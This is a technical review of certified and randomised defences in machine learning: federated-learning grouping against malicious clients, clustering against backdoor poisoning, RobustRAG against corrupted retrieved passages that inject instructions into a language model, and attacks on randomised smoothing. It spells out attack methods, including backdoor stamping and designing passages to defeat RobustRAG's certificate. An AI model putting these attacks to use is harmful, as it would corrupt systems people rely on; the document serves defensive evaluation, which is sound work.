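Hashing assigns clients to groups without regard to their data, which can lead to wrong votes when those data differ. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies 100 clients who each hold images from only two of ten classes. On MNIST, 20 clients have only 0s and 1s, another 20 have only 2s and 3s, and so on. If a server hashes these clients into 20 groups, a given group has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting nobody who holds 7s. Its model will then be trained without any 7s and will vote for another digit when given one.

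CARVY-FL tries to give every group some of each kind of data without asking the clients what they hold:

1. Each client trains the same initial model on its own data for one epoch (one pass through the data) and sends the server the resulting change in the weights.
2. The server compresses each change to 20 numbers and clusters the clients with X-means, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
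3. The server shuffles each cluster, then builds groups by taking one client from every cluster that still has any left.
4. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote.

If the clustering works, it finds five clusters of 20 clients, and the server builds 20 groups of five clients that together cover all ten classes. The number of groups always equals the size of the largest cluster.

The table shows how many malicious clients each defence can tolerate before its certified accuracy falls to a given level, for MNIST with 50 training images per client. With 20 groups, the maximum for any method is 10 malicious clients.

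| Certified accuracy stays above | CARVY-FL | FLCert with 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 clients | 2 clients |
| 60% | 9 clients | 3 clients |
| 40% | 9 clients | 4 clients |
| 20% | 9 clients | 5 clients |

Without malicious clients, the two defences were almost equally accurate, at 90.2% and 89.7%. CARVY-FL's certified accuracy also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point over ten runs, compared with about 10 points for FLCert at four malicious clients.

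On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, CARVY-FL again withstood up to about twice as many malicious clients. But X-means wrongly merged clients with different data in one run out of ten, both with 50 images per client and with 500. In those runs, the server built 25 groups instead of 20, and certified accuracy was lower than in the other runs, though still higher than FLCert's.

### What an honest run certifies

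Nakada and colleagues compute certified accuracy by training with honest clients only and counting the test images whose margin is at least 2m. They concede that a malicious client may manipulate its update to influence which cluster it joins, a disadvantage they note compared with random grouping. A client that changes cluster also moves honest clients between groups, so the damage can go beyond the attacker's own placement.

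The certificate can then fail. Suppose, for example, that four clients (c1 to c4) hold only photographs of cats and four (d1 to d4) hold only photographs of dogs. Client c1 is malicious and sends a first update that looks like a dog client's. The table shows the groups and their votes on a photograph of a cat if the server takes the clients in order.

| Group | Everyone honest | Vote | Under attack | Vote |
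|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1, d1 | Cat | c1, c2 | Dog |
| 2 | c2, d2 | Cat | c3, d1 | Cat |
| 3 | c3, d3 | Cat | c4, d2 | Cat |
| 4 | c4, d4 | Cat | d3 | Dog |
| 5 | – | – | d4 | Dog |

In the honest run, cat wins by four votes to none, which certifies the prediction against at least one malicious client. But one malicious client can make dog win by three votes to two. It controls only the first group, but it also leaves two honest dog clients in groups of their own, where they train models without any cat examples. CARVY-FL shuffles the clusters, so c1 will not always come first. The attack works whenever c1 is in a group with a cat client, which happens three times in five.

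The same thing can happen with 100 clients. If five of the clients with 0s and 1s imitate those with 2s and 3s, the two clusters have 15 and 25 members, and the server builds 25 groups. Only 15 groups contain an honest client with 0s and 1s, and on average three of those also contain a malicious client. About 12 of the 25 groups can therefore be expected to recognise a 0 or a 1, while the calculation from the honest run assumes 15 out of 20. The correct digit may still win, because the other 13 groups may not all vote for the same wrong digit. But its majority is no longer guaranteed, even on images that the honest run certified against nine malicious clients.

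Certified accuracy from an honest run is a valid lower bound if the attacker compromises clients after the server has fixed the groups, or if the attacker's clients send honest first updates and start poisoning later. It is not a lower bound against a stronger attacker who can influence the clustering. The figure that Nakada and colleagues describe as a lower bound for any placement of the attackers holds for any placement within a given set of groups, but it does not cover attacks that change the groups.

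Recomputing the margins after the attack helps only partly. A large enough margin shows that the answer is the same as if the malicious clients had trained honestly in the same groups. But the attacker may have arranged the groups so that the answer is wrong even if those clients train honestly.

It is unclear how much accuracy an attacker could remove this way. Reshuffling alone probably does little harm, since certified accuracy on MNIST hardly varied between runs with different shuffles. Changing the number of groups looks more dangerous. In a separate MNIST experiment, Nakada and colleagues set the number of groups by hand and measured the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients. The area was 853 with 20 groups, 706 with 25 and 220 with 50. An attacker would therefore want to make the largest cluster as big as possible, for instance with updates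 that cause X-means to merge two clusters.

### CARVY-FL's attack test

Nakada and colleagues also ran a backdoor attack on both defences, with 500 training images per client. Each malicious client stamped a small square on 900 images from nine classes, relabelled them all as class 0, and scaled up its update to dominate its group's average. The attack succeeded on a stamped test image if the vote went to class 0.

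For CARVY-FL, the experimenters spread 10 malicious clients over as many of the 20 groups as possible, so the clients reached 10 groups. For FLCert, they used the hash to assign clients to groups, and 10 malicious clients reached 8.7 ± 0.64 groups. This is close to the 8.3 expected when an attacker places clients without knowing the grouping.

With eight malicious clients, the attack success rate was about 50% lower for CARVY-FL than for FLCert on MNIST, and about 40% lower on Fashion-MNIST. With 10 or 11 malicious clients, CARVY-FL did worse in some cases. Ten corrupted groups out of 20 can force a tie, and ties here go to class 0, the attacker's target.

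The placement favoured FLCert, so the test probably understates CARVY-FL's advantage at eight malicious clients. That advantage is fair evidence that mixing the classes makes the vote harder to overturn once the groups are fixed. At 10 and 11 clients, the test cannot separate the effect of the grouping method from that of the placement. An attacker who knows the hash could put 10 clients into 10 groups under FLCert too, so the comparison needs a run with that placement.

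The more important missing experiment is an attack on the clustering. In the existing test, the experimenters chose the malicious clients' positions, so the clients did not have to manipulate their first updates to obtain them. A tester should let malicious clients imitate another type of client in the first epoch, have the server cluster everyone again, and only then start the poisoning. A second version, in which the same clients train honestly after the first epoch, would show how much of the damage comes from the grouping alone. Both versions should measure accuracy on ordinary test images, because the certified figure refers to that accuracy. If this accuracy fell below the certified accuracy from the honest run, the certified figure would have failed as a bound in practice as well as in theory.

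### Spreading poison over a computed partition

At least one defence that groups data by its content has faced an attacker who targets the grouping. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) partitions a training set to find and remove poisoned images. The defence has no certificate against a stated number of poisoned images. It has a theorem about separating clean from poisoned data, which assumes that training on one kind does not improve a model's performance on the other.

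The defence repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and keeps the examples that the model fits best, until it has a subset in which training on some examples helps a model fit the others. It sets this subset aside and repeats the process on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10, three passes of eight rounds produce 24 subsets. The defence then trains one model on each subset, has the models vote on the label of every training image, and removes many of the images whose labels disagree with the vote. This works best if the poisoned images are concentrated in a few subsets, because the models trained on clean data can then outvote the others.

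The adaptive attacker tries to prevent this concentration by running the partitioning algorithm on the clean data with the defender's settings, then poisoning the same percentage of images in every subset. Jin and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes at three poisoning rates, making 24 scenarios. They counted the defence as successful if the attacker's trigger worked on fewer than 1% of test images from the source class. The defence succeeded in 22 scenarios when the attacker chose images at random, and in 20 when the attacker used the partition.

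The adaptive attacker raised the number of failures from two to four, and the number of serious failures from one to four. With randomly chosen images, the trigger worked 1.2% of the time in one failure, a near miss, and 74.4% of the time in the other. Against the adaptive attacker, the four failures had rates of 8.2%, 64.5%, 69.4% and 74.0%, and all involved making the model mistake birds or cats for dogs. Each rate is a median of only three runs.

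The attacker partitioned the clean data, but the defender partitions the poisoned data, which may split differently. An attacker could partition the poisoned data too, see where the poison ended up, and choose different images until it was well spread. Jin and colleagues did not try this, so success in 20 of 24 scenarios is an optimistic estimate of the defence's robustness.

### Voting over retrieved passages

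In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using passages that a search system finds in a collection such as the web. An attacker who can publish web pages may get one of them retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

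For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. This works badly for free text, where "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG can instead count how many answers contain each keyword and keep the keywords that appear in enough of them. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Another version works one word, or part of a word, at a time, adding up across the groups the probabilities that the model gives to each possible continuation. A corrupted group can change any vote count, keyword count or probability total by at most 1.

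The threat model lets the attacker insert k′ passages at any rank in the search results. The system retrieves a fixed number of passages, so the inserted ones push out the lowest-ranked honest ones. With ten passages in groups of one and k′ = 1, the top nine honest passages always remain. In a multiple-choice vote, the leading answer is therefore safe if it is at least two votes ahead among those nine.

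Larger groups give the model more passages to use at once, but make the grouping unstable. RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the ranking, so one inserted passage can shift every passage below it. With six passages in pairs, the groups before an attack are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The table shows what happens when an attacker inserts passage X and passage 6 drops out.

| Rank of X | Groups | Groups without X |
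|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | X with 1; 2–3; 4–5 | 2–3; 4–5 |
| 3 or 4 | 1–2; X with 3; 4–5 | 1–2; 4–5 |
| 5 or 6 | 1–2; 3–4; X with 5 | 1–2; 3–4 |

If X is at the top, none of the original pairs survives, although X is in only one group. A certificate based on the original pairs' votes would therefore be invalid, for the same reason as CARVY-FL's. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by checking every set of ranks the attacker could choose. For each set, they run the certification on the groups without malicious passages, then take the lowest result across all sets. With ten passages, there are 10 sets to check if the attacker inserts one passage and 120 if it inserts three. If the attacker can instead replace passages of its choice, the number of cases is squared.

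The defender can therefore still certify a grouping that the attacker can influence if the defender can check every grouping the attacker could produce. This looks impractical for CARVY-FL, because malicious clients can send any update they like and checking a single grouping means retraining about 20 models.

The table gives results for the language model Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages, each in its own group, and one malicious passage. One attack gives the model instructions to follow, and the other gives it false information.

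| | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under instruction attack | Accuracy under false-information attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| RobustRAG, summed probabilities | 62% | 37% | 57% | 56% |

For the keyword version, residual robustness is between 38% and 72%. Xiang and colleagues used published attacks that were not designed for RobustRAG, so 72% may be far too high. An attacker could build a better attack from the certification procedure, which tries every combination of keywords that a malicious passage could add to those the model will see, and records the final answer for each. If one of these answers is wrong, the attacker can write a passage that makes the model mention the keywords that lead to it.

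Some of the certified scores for longer texts are not true lower bounds. When there were too many possible responses to grade, Xiang and colleagues sometimes graded a random sample of 100 and reported the lowest score, but the sample may not have included the worst response. They mark these scores as approximate.

An attacker can also try to raise k′, the number of malicious passages the system retrieves, by publishing more pages. Publishing 50 pages written to match a question might get several into the top ten. Certified accuracy falls as k′ grows and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues argue that k′ is usually small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top results. They leave the defence of the retrieval step to future work.

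*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later and similar defence, also sets the attacker's budget after retrieval. In its default experiments, one of the eight retrieved texts is poisoned (20%, rounded down). The method samples several subsets of three texts and combines the results. These subsets can overlap, and one poisoned text appears in 21 of the 56 possible subsets. With two poisoned texts, 36 of the 56 contain at least one, so a simple majority vote over all the subsets could no longer guarantee the answer.

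For either defence, a tester should plant documents in a copy of the collection and count how many of them the system retrieves for each question. The certificate applies only to questions where that number is within the budget. The share of such questions is measured under one particular attack on the search system, and a better attack could lower it.

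## Attacking smoothed classifiers with and without their certificates

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of it, so an attacker has to find one change to the input that alters most of those predictions. Standard attacks such as PGD were built to fool a single network, so a tester who runs one unchanged against the base classifier learns little about how robust the vote is.

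### Why the base classifier is the wrong target

The base classifier receives only noisy copies of the attacker's image, and these are far from the image itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. The adversarial perturbations of interest have lengths of around 0.5 to 1. An attack on the base classifier searches for one misclassified point close to the original image, and hardly any of the noisy copies will be near that point.

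Attacking the base classifier instead of the smoothed one can make the smoothed classifier look either less or more robust than it is. Suppose the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and the base classifier outputs "cat" everywhere except in a gap of width 0.01, where it outputs "dog". An attack on the base classifier succeeds as soon as it reaches the gap, but at most 0.4% of the noisy copies can fall there, so the smoothed classifier's vote hardly changes.

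Now suppose that the base classifier outputs "cat" between 0 and 2 and "dog" everywhere else, and that the original input is 1.2. An attack on the base classifier has to move the input to 2 to change the output. The smoothed classifier's output already changes at 1.93, because some of the noisy copies fall below 0 and also count as votes for "dog". The attack on the base classifier therefore overstates the smoothed classifier's robustness.

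Recent work still uses weak attacks of this kind. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* tests its smoothed detector with a transfer attack, which reuses inputs built to fool another model. The paper attributes the large gap between attacked and certified accuracy to a cautious statistical bound, computed from only 200 noisy copies of each input. The bound may explain part of the gap, but an attack that ignores the smoothing would leave a gap too. Certifying with more copies and attacking the vote directly would separate the two causes.

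An attacker can also keep targeting the base classifier but look for a whole region of misclassified images. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) collect many adversarial images with an ordinary attack, fit a box around them, and shrink the box until a verifier proves that the network misclassifies every image inside it. On CIFAR-10, one such box contained about 10⁵⁷³ images. If each of the 3,072 values has 256 possible levels, the box spans an average of only about 1.5 levels per value, which is tiny compared with the noise. Even so, Dimitrov and colleagues report that these regions were significantly more effective against smoothing than the individual attacks they started from.

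### Averaging over the noise

The general method for attacking randomised defences is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. At each step, the attacker draws several sets of random values from the same distribution as the defence, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average to update the input. The gradient from one draw depends heavily on that draw's noise, so averaging helps the attacker find changes that work for most draws.

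With a smoothed classifier, it matters a great deal what the attacker averages. Write F(x) for the probability that the base network gives to the correct label, and δ₁, …, δₘ for m noise vectors. The attacker could try to maximise the average of the losses,

(1/m) Σ −log F(x + δᵢ),

or the loss of the average,

−log [(1/m) Σ F(x + δᵢ)].

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues presented what they describe as an attack on the smoothed classifier itself. Cohen and colleagues had tried what the paper describes as a search for images that fool the base classifier in spite of the noise, and found it ineffective.

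A small example with two labels and four noisy copies shows why. The attacker is choosing between two altered images, A and B.

| | Probability of the correct label on each copy | Votes for the correct label | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 3 of 4 | 2.38 | 0.39 |
| Image B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The average of the losses is higher for A, where the network is extremely wrong about one copy and right about the other three, but the loss of the average is higher for B, where the attacker wins all four votes. The first objective divides each copy's gradient by that copy's own probability, so copies the attacker has already won dominate the next step. The second divides every copy's gradient by the same number.

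The attack of Salman and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors with the defender's σ and add them to the current image.
2. Average the probability of the correct label over the copies, and compute the gradient of minus its logarithm.
3. Move the image a short step in that direction, keeping it within the allowed distance ε as in PGD.
4. After a fixed number of steps, give the image to the real smoothed classifier, with fresh noise, and count a wrong label or an abstention as a success.

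The attack uses probabilities in step 2 because the votes have no useful gradient. A very small change to the image usually doesn't change any copy's vote. The attacker therefore optimises an approximation of the vote. Sharpening the probabilities, so that each is closer to 0 or 1, would make the approximation more accurate but harder to optimise. Salman and colleagues leave open whether this would give a stronger attack.

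The strength of the attack depends heavily on the number of noise vectors, m. Salman and colleagues ran a 20-step attack against the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues with m set to 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128. With one noise vector, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger as m increased, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128. With m = 128, attacking one image takes 20 × 128 = 2,560 gradient computations. Testers who report using expectation over transformation should therefore give the number of draws, because with too few the attack can be weaker than the one it is meant to replace.

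Accuracy under attack rose when the smoothed classifier voted over more noisy copies of the input, because it abstained less often. Two tests of the same network with the same attack can therefore give different results if one uses fewer copies to save computing time.

Salman and colleagues also describe a version that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies each noise vector by the probability that the network gives the correct label when that noise is added, then averages the results. Votes can replace the probabilities, which would suit an attacker who can query the base classifier but has no access to its internals. The method was quite weak in practice, and they suspect that the estimates were too noisy. A rough calculation supports this. If the votes on a CIFAR-10 image split evenly, the random error with 128 draws is about nine times as long as the largest gradient the smoothed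 classifier could have. The attacker would need nearly 10,000 draws per step to reduce the error to the length of that gradient.

### Accuracy under the direct attack

Salman and colleagues plot accuracy under attack as curves, and note that their classifiers have a higher certified accuracy than the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues have under attack. The attacked accuracy of the older classifiers therefore lies between the printed certified accuracies of the older and newer classifiers. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 and date from 2019.

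| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, certified | Cohen and colleagues, under attack | Salman and colleagues, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 61–73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43–58% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 22–38% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 13–29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 7–18% | 18% |

At a radius of 0.5, the residual robustness of the older classifiers is therefore known to within 15 points. Each figure is for the classifier that did best at that radius, so a row may combine results from networks with different σ. Someone testing a particular network needs both figures for that network.

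Salman and colleagues achieved the higher certified accuracy in the last column by using the attack to generate training images, adding noise to them, and training the base classifier to label them correctly. The certification method stayed the same. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. When they trained on images that fooled the base classifier instead, certified accuracy was noticeably lower, which is further evidence that fooling the base classifier is a different problem from fooling the smoothed classifier's vote.

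### The Certification Aware Attack

The direct attack uses the defender's noise but ignores the certificates. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the certificates to choose how far to move. Every input on which the classifier doesn't abstain has a certificate, including the altered images that an attacker tries along the way. The classifier gives the same label throughout the certified region, so the attacker can skip that region if the label is still correct, and every image in it is a successful attack if the label is wrong.

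Their Certification Aware Attack looks for the smallest change that gives the wrong label, and has two phases:

1. While the label is unchanged, find the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two labels' shares of the vote. Step in that direction, going slightly further than the certified radius.
2. Once the label has changed, move straight back towards the original image, going slightly less far than the certified radius of the wrong label. Repeat until there is hardly any room left.

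The earlier example, where the input is a single number, shows how this works. The base classifier answers "cat" between 0 and 2 and "dog" elsewhere, σ is 1, and the original input is 1.2. In the first phase, the attacker steps 5% further than the radius, or 0.5 if that is larger. In the second, the attacker moves back 95% of the radius. The vote shares have no sampling error.

| Step | Input | Distance from original | Share for "cat" | Label | Certified radius |
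|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.200 | 0 | 67.3% | Cat | 0.448 |
| 1 | 1.700 | 0.500 | 57.3% | Cat | 0.185 |
| 2 | 2.200 | 1.000 | 40.7% | Dog | 0.236 |
| 3 | 1.976 | 0.776 | 48.5% | Dog | 0.036 |
| 4 | 1.941 | 0.741 | 49.7% | Dog | 0.007 |

The first certificate rules out every point up to 1.648, so the attacker makes no queries there. After two steps the label is wrong, but the change is larger than necessary. The certificate for "dog" at 2.2 then guarantees that the attacker can move back by 0.224 and keep the wrong label. After two such moves the change is 0.741, compared with the smallest possible change of 0.733.

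The original certificate still holds, because it guarantees only that no change within 0.448 alters the label, and the successful change is 65% larger than that. The certificate is loose here because its proof assumes a single boundary on one side of the input, while this classifier has boundaries on both sides.

The attacker needs a minimum step in the first phase because the certified radius shrinks towards zero near the boundary. Without a minimum, the attacker would approach the boundary in ever smaller steps and might never cross it. Cullen and colleagues also set a maximum step, which they found had the most influence on the trade-off between success rate and attack size.

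The full attack also keeps all the earlier certificates. In the first phase, it looks along the chosen direction for the first point outside every region already known to have the original label. In the second, it goes back as far as it can within the regions known to have the wrong label. The second phase sticks with the first wrong label it finds, even if another wrong label is closer to the original image.

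### What the certificate adds to the attack

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ at 0.5 and 1.0. They compared it with four established attacks and ran all of them against the smoothed vote shares instead of the base classifier, replacing the hard vote with a differentiable approximation to provide gradients. They explored a wide range of settings for three attacks (their own, PGD and Carlini–Wagner) and chose the settings for each that came closest to the certified radius while succeeding on at least 90% of images. If no settings reached 90%, they took those with the highest success rate.

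The table gives results for σ = 0.5. Success rates are shares of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The last three columns are medians.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Size of change (ℓ2) | Excess over certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Certification Aware Attack | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 s |
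| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% | 0.08 s |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% | 3.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% | 28.37 s |
| ImageNet, Certification Aware Attack | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 s |

PGD is the most informative comparison on CIFAR-10 because it had a similar success rate, a similar choice of settings and the same access to the vote shares. Using the certificates made the median change about 10% smaller and the attack about four times faster. AutoAttack's figure of 4.00 is a poor measure of the value of certificates because AutoAttack mainly searches within a fixed distance that the user sets, and Cullen and colleagues did not try a range of distances because of the computation required.

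The ImageNet medians are harder to compare because they include only successful attacks. If an attack fails on the difficult images, its median covers mostly the easy ones. At σ = 1.0, the Certification Aware Attack had a median of 1.43 and succeeded on 52% of images, while PGD had a median of 3.42 and succeeded on 91%. If failures counted as infinitely large changes, the Certification Aware Attack's median over all images would be close to the largest change among its successes. We also have less evidence that the rival attacks had good settings on ImageNet, because the search for PGD and Carlini–Wagner settings used only 50 images there, compared with 500 elsewhere.

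Median attack sizes give an upper bound on accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, half of the Certification Aware Attack's successes, or about 45% of the correctly classified images, needed a change of 0.83 or less, so at most about 55% of those images are robust at that distance. For PGD, the bound is 54% at 0.92. On ImageNet, it is 68% at 1.14 for the Certification Aware Attack and 59% at 2.05 for PGD. Reporting accuracy at every distance, with failed attacks included, would avoid the problem with the medians, which cover only successful attacks.

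Cullen and colleagues state that their attack does not invalidate any certificate, since every successful change is larger than the certified radius of the original image. The attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which complements the certificate's lower limit. For half of the CIFAR-10 images on which the attack succeeded, the true distance is at most 1.56 times the certified radius, so a better proof could not extend those certificates by more than 56%.

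The remaining gap may be due to the attack or to the proof. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that building an optimal attack is intractable in general, so no tester can be sure of having found the smallest change. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius that accounts for how quickly the base classifier's output can change. The standard proof allows for a base classifier that changes its answer abruptly at a boundary, so it may understate the radius for a network that changes more gradually.

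The attack did less well on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that tries to enlarge certified radii during training. With σ = 0.5, it succeeded on 77% of images, compared with 95% for PGD and 100% for DeepFool. These networks' certified radii were about a tenth as large as those in the main experiment, so they probably gave the attacker little help. Cullen and colleagues think a wider choice of settings would improve the results. Until someone shows this, a tester should also run PGD on the vote shares and keep the smallest successful change for each image.

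Cullen and colleagues also don't compare their attack directly with that of Salman and colleagues. They classify that attack as a training method, and name Cohen and colleagues as the only ones to have attacked certified models after training. But Salman and colleagues ran their attack against trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, with up to 128 noise vectors. The PGD attack in the table is similar, but approximates the vote differently.

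Cullen and colleagues also applied the idea beyond smoothing, to an MNIST network certified by interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of the network can take when the input varies within set limits. Their attack again did better than PGD, though they did not fully explore the settings of either attack.

### Certifiable black-box attacks and the 12.80% ceiling

An attacker can also use the mathematics of smoothing to certify the attack. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who sees only the label a model returns. The attacker looks for an image x′ that the model usually mislabels when random noise is added, and can then draw any number of noisy copies of x′, each with a guaranteed minimum chance of success.

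The attacker first queries the model with many noisy versions of x′ and computes a lower confidence bound, p_adv, on the share that it gets wrong. If p_adv is higher than the required success rate p, the attacker can move x′ closer to the original image. The guarantee survives any move of length up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

With σ = 0.25, p_adv = 0.99 and p = 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 − 1.28), or about 0.26. The reasoning is the same as for a certified radius, except that the attacker uses it to guarantee wrong answers.

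Hong and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images. With σ = 0.25 for both training and attack, they could guarantee a 90% success rate per noisy image on 87.20% of the test images. They conclude that the certified accuracy of randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 is at most 12.80%.

This conclusion leaves out the size of the attack. The adversarial images differed from the originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 16.07, a typical change of about 74 of the 255 steps in every colour value. With σ = 0.25, a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% error rate has a radius of at most about 0.95, even if all the copies agree, and the attack is about 17 times as large. Certified accuracy at a distance of 16 was already zero before the attack, and the result does not limit certified accuracy at 0.25 or 0.5.

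Hong and colleagues also queried the noise-trained base classifier directly in this experiment and did not run the certification procedure. Still, if at least 90% of the noisy copies of x′ get a wrong label, the correct label has at most 10% of the votes and cannot win outright among ten classes, so x′ itself fools a smoothed classifier with the same σ. But x′ was on average 11.84 away from the original image, more than 12 times the largest possible certified radius.

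The same experiment suggests that training with noise made the attack harder. Against an ordinary classifier, x′ was only 2.34 away from the original on average, and the attack took about 14 query rounds, compared with about 34 against the noise-trained classifier. At 1,000 noisy images per round, 34 rounds take roughly 34,000 queries per attacked image.

*Fine-grained Synthesis* makes a similar claim to have broken a certified defence.

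*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack that adjusts the inputs of an image generator instead of making small changes to pixels. The attack reduced a smoothed ImageNet classifier's accuracy (σ = 0.5) from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% when it adjusted the generator's noise inputs and 21.7% when it adjusted the style inputs. The attack didn't limit these changes to a certified ℓ2 radius, so the result doesn't refute the defence's claim.

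Black-box attacks with smaller changes can still give a defender information that certificates don't. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran state-of-the-art black-box attacks against smoothed classifiers and found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that stop such attacks while preserving accuracy. Someone who runs a service that outsiders can only query should therefore test the settings in use, and not choose them by certified accuracy alone.

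### Should defenders publish their certificates?

Cullen and colleagues conclude from their attack that defenders should treat certificates as highly confidential. They grant that hiding the radius alone achieves little, because anyone who knows σ and the class probabilities can work it out from the radius formula. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted label.

The attacker doesn't even need to know σ exactly. In some of their experiments, the attack still found smaller changes than competing attacks when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%. They also accept that a determined attacker could train a substitute for the model and compute certificates from that, though this would take more resources. *RRISE* (2026) suggests that part of this is feasible. It trains a network to predict a smoothed classifier's class probabilities directly, without running many noisy copies of each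 new input. The method is meant to let defenders certify inputs with less computation, but an attacker who could collect suitable training data might use it too.

The experiments do not show how much protection secrecy would give, because the attackers had access to gradients and vote shares and could compute the certificates themselves. A fair test would give two query-only attackers the same number of queries, and show one the radii and the other only labels. Cullen and colleagues leave the effectiveness of withholding this information to future work.

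Publishing a certificate cannot make it false, so an attacker can gain only beyond the certified radius. Keeping certificates secret makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a radius is too large because of a programming error or a false assumption. It also prevents them from using the Certification Aware Attack to measure how tight the certificates are, which Cullen and colleagues regard as one of the attack's main uses. They defend publishing their attack on the grounds that disclosure improves security. The work of Salman and colleagues, who released their code and trained models, is a case in which a published attack led to higher certified accuracy.

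These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate live services from evaluations. A service that answers anonymous queries has little reason to return a radius or class probabilities with each answer, unless the user needs them to make a decision. In an evaluation, testers should have σ, the vote shares and the certification code, and the defender's reported accuracy under attack should come from attacks that used all three.

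## Randomised defences that have no certificate

Many randomised defences have no certificate, and so no proven minimum robustness. Their residual robustness could be anywhere from zero to the lowest accuracy under attack found so far, and adaptive attacks have often lowered that figure substantially.

### The record up to 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a certificate. They reduced six to about 0% accuracy and partly broke a seventh, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

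Most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. The broken defences had made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may use randomness, so the gradient changes from one query to the next. Or it may run a network many times in a row, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

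Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with steps that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if each such step were a similar smooth function. If a step only cleans up the image, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

Defenders responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had been through such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The attacks needed no new techniques. The designers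 had often reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, is a randomised detector. It adds noise to an input and rejects the input if the noise changes the network's scores too much, assuming that adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones. Its designers tested it with PGD averaged over the noise, and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. But PGD's objective makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, which the detector can recognise. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network gave both the same scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. When they averaged the new objective over the noise, it caught none.

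The defence *k-Winners-Take-All* keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for a network that had also trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step of their attack, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

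### Random image transformations

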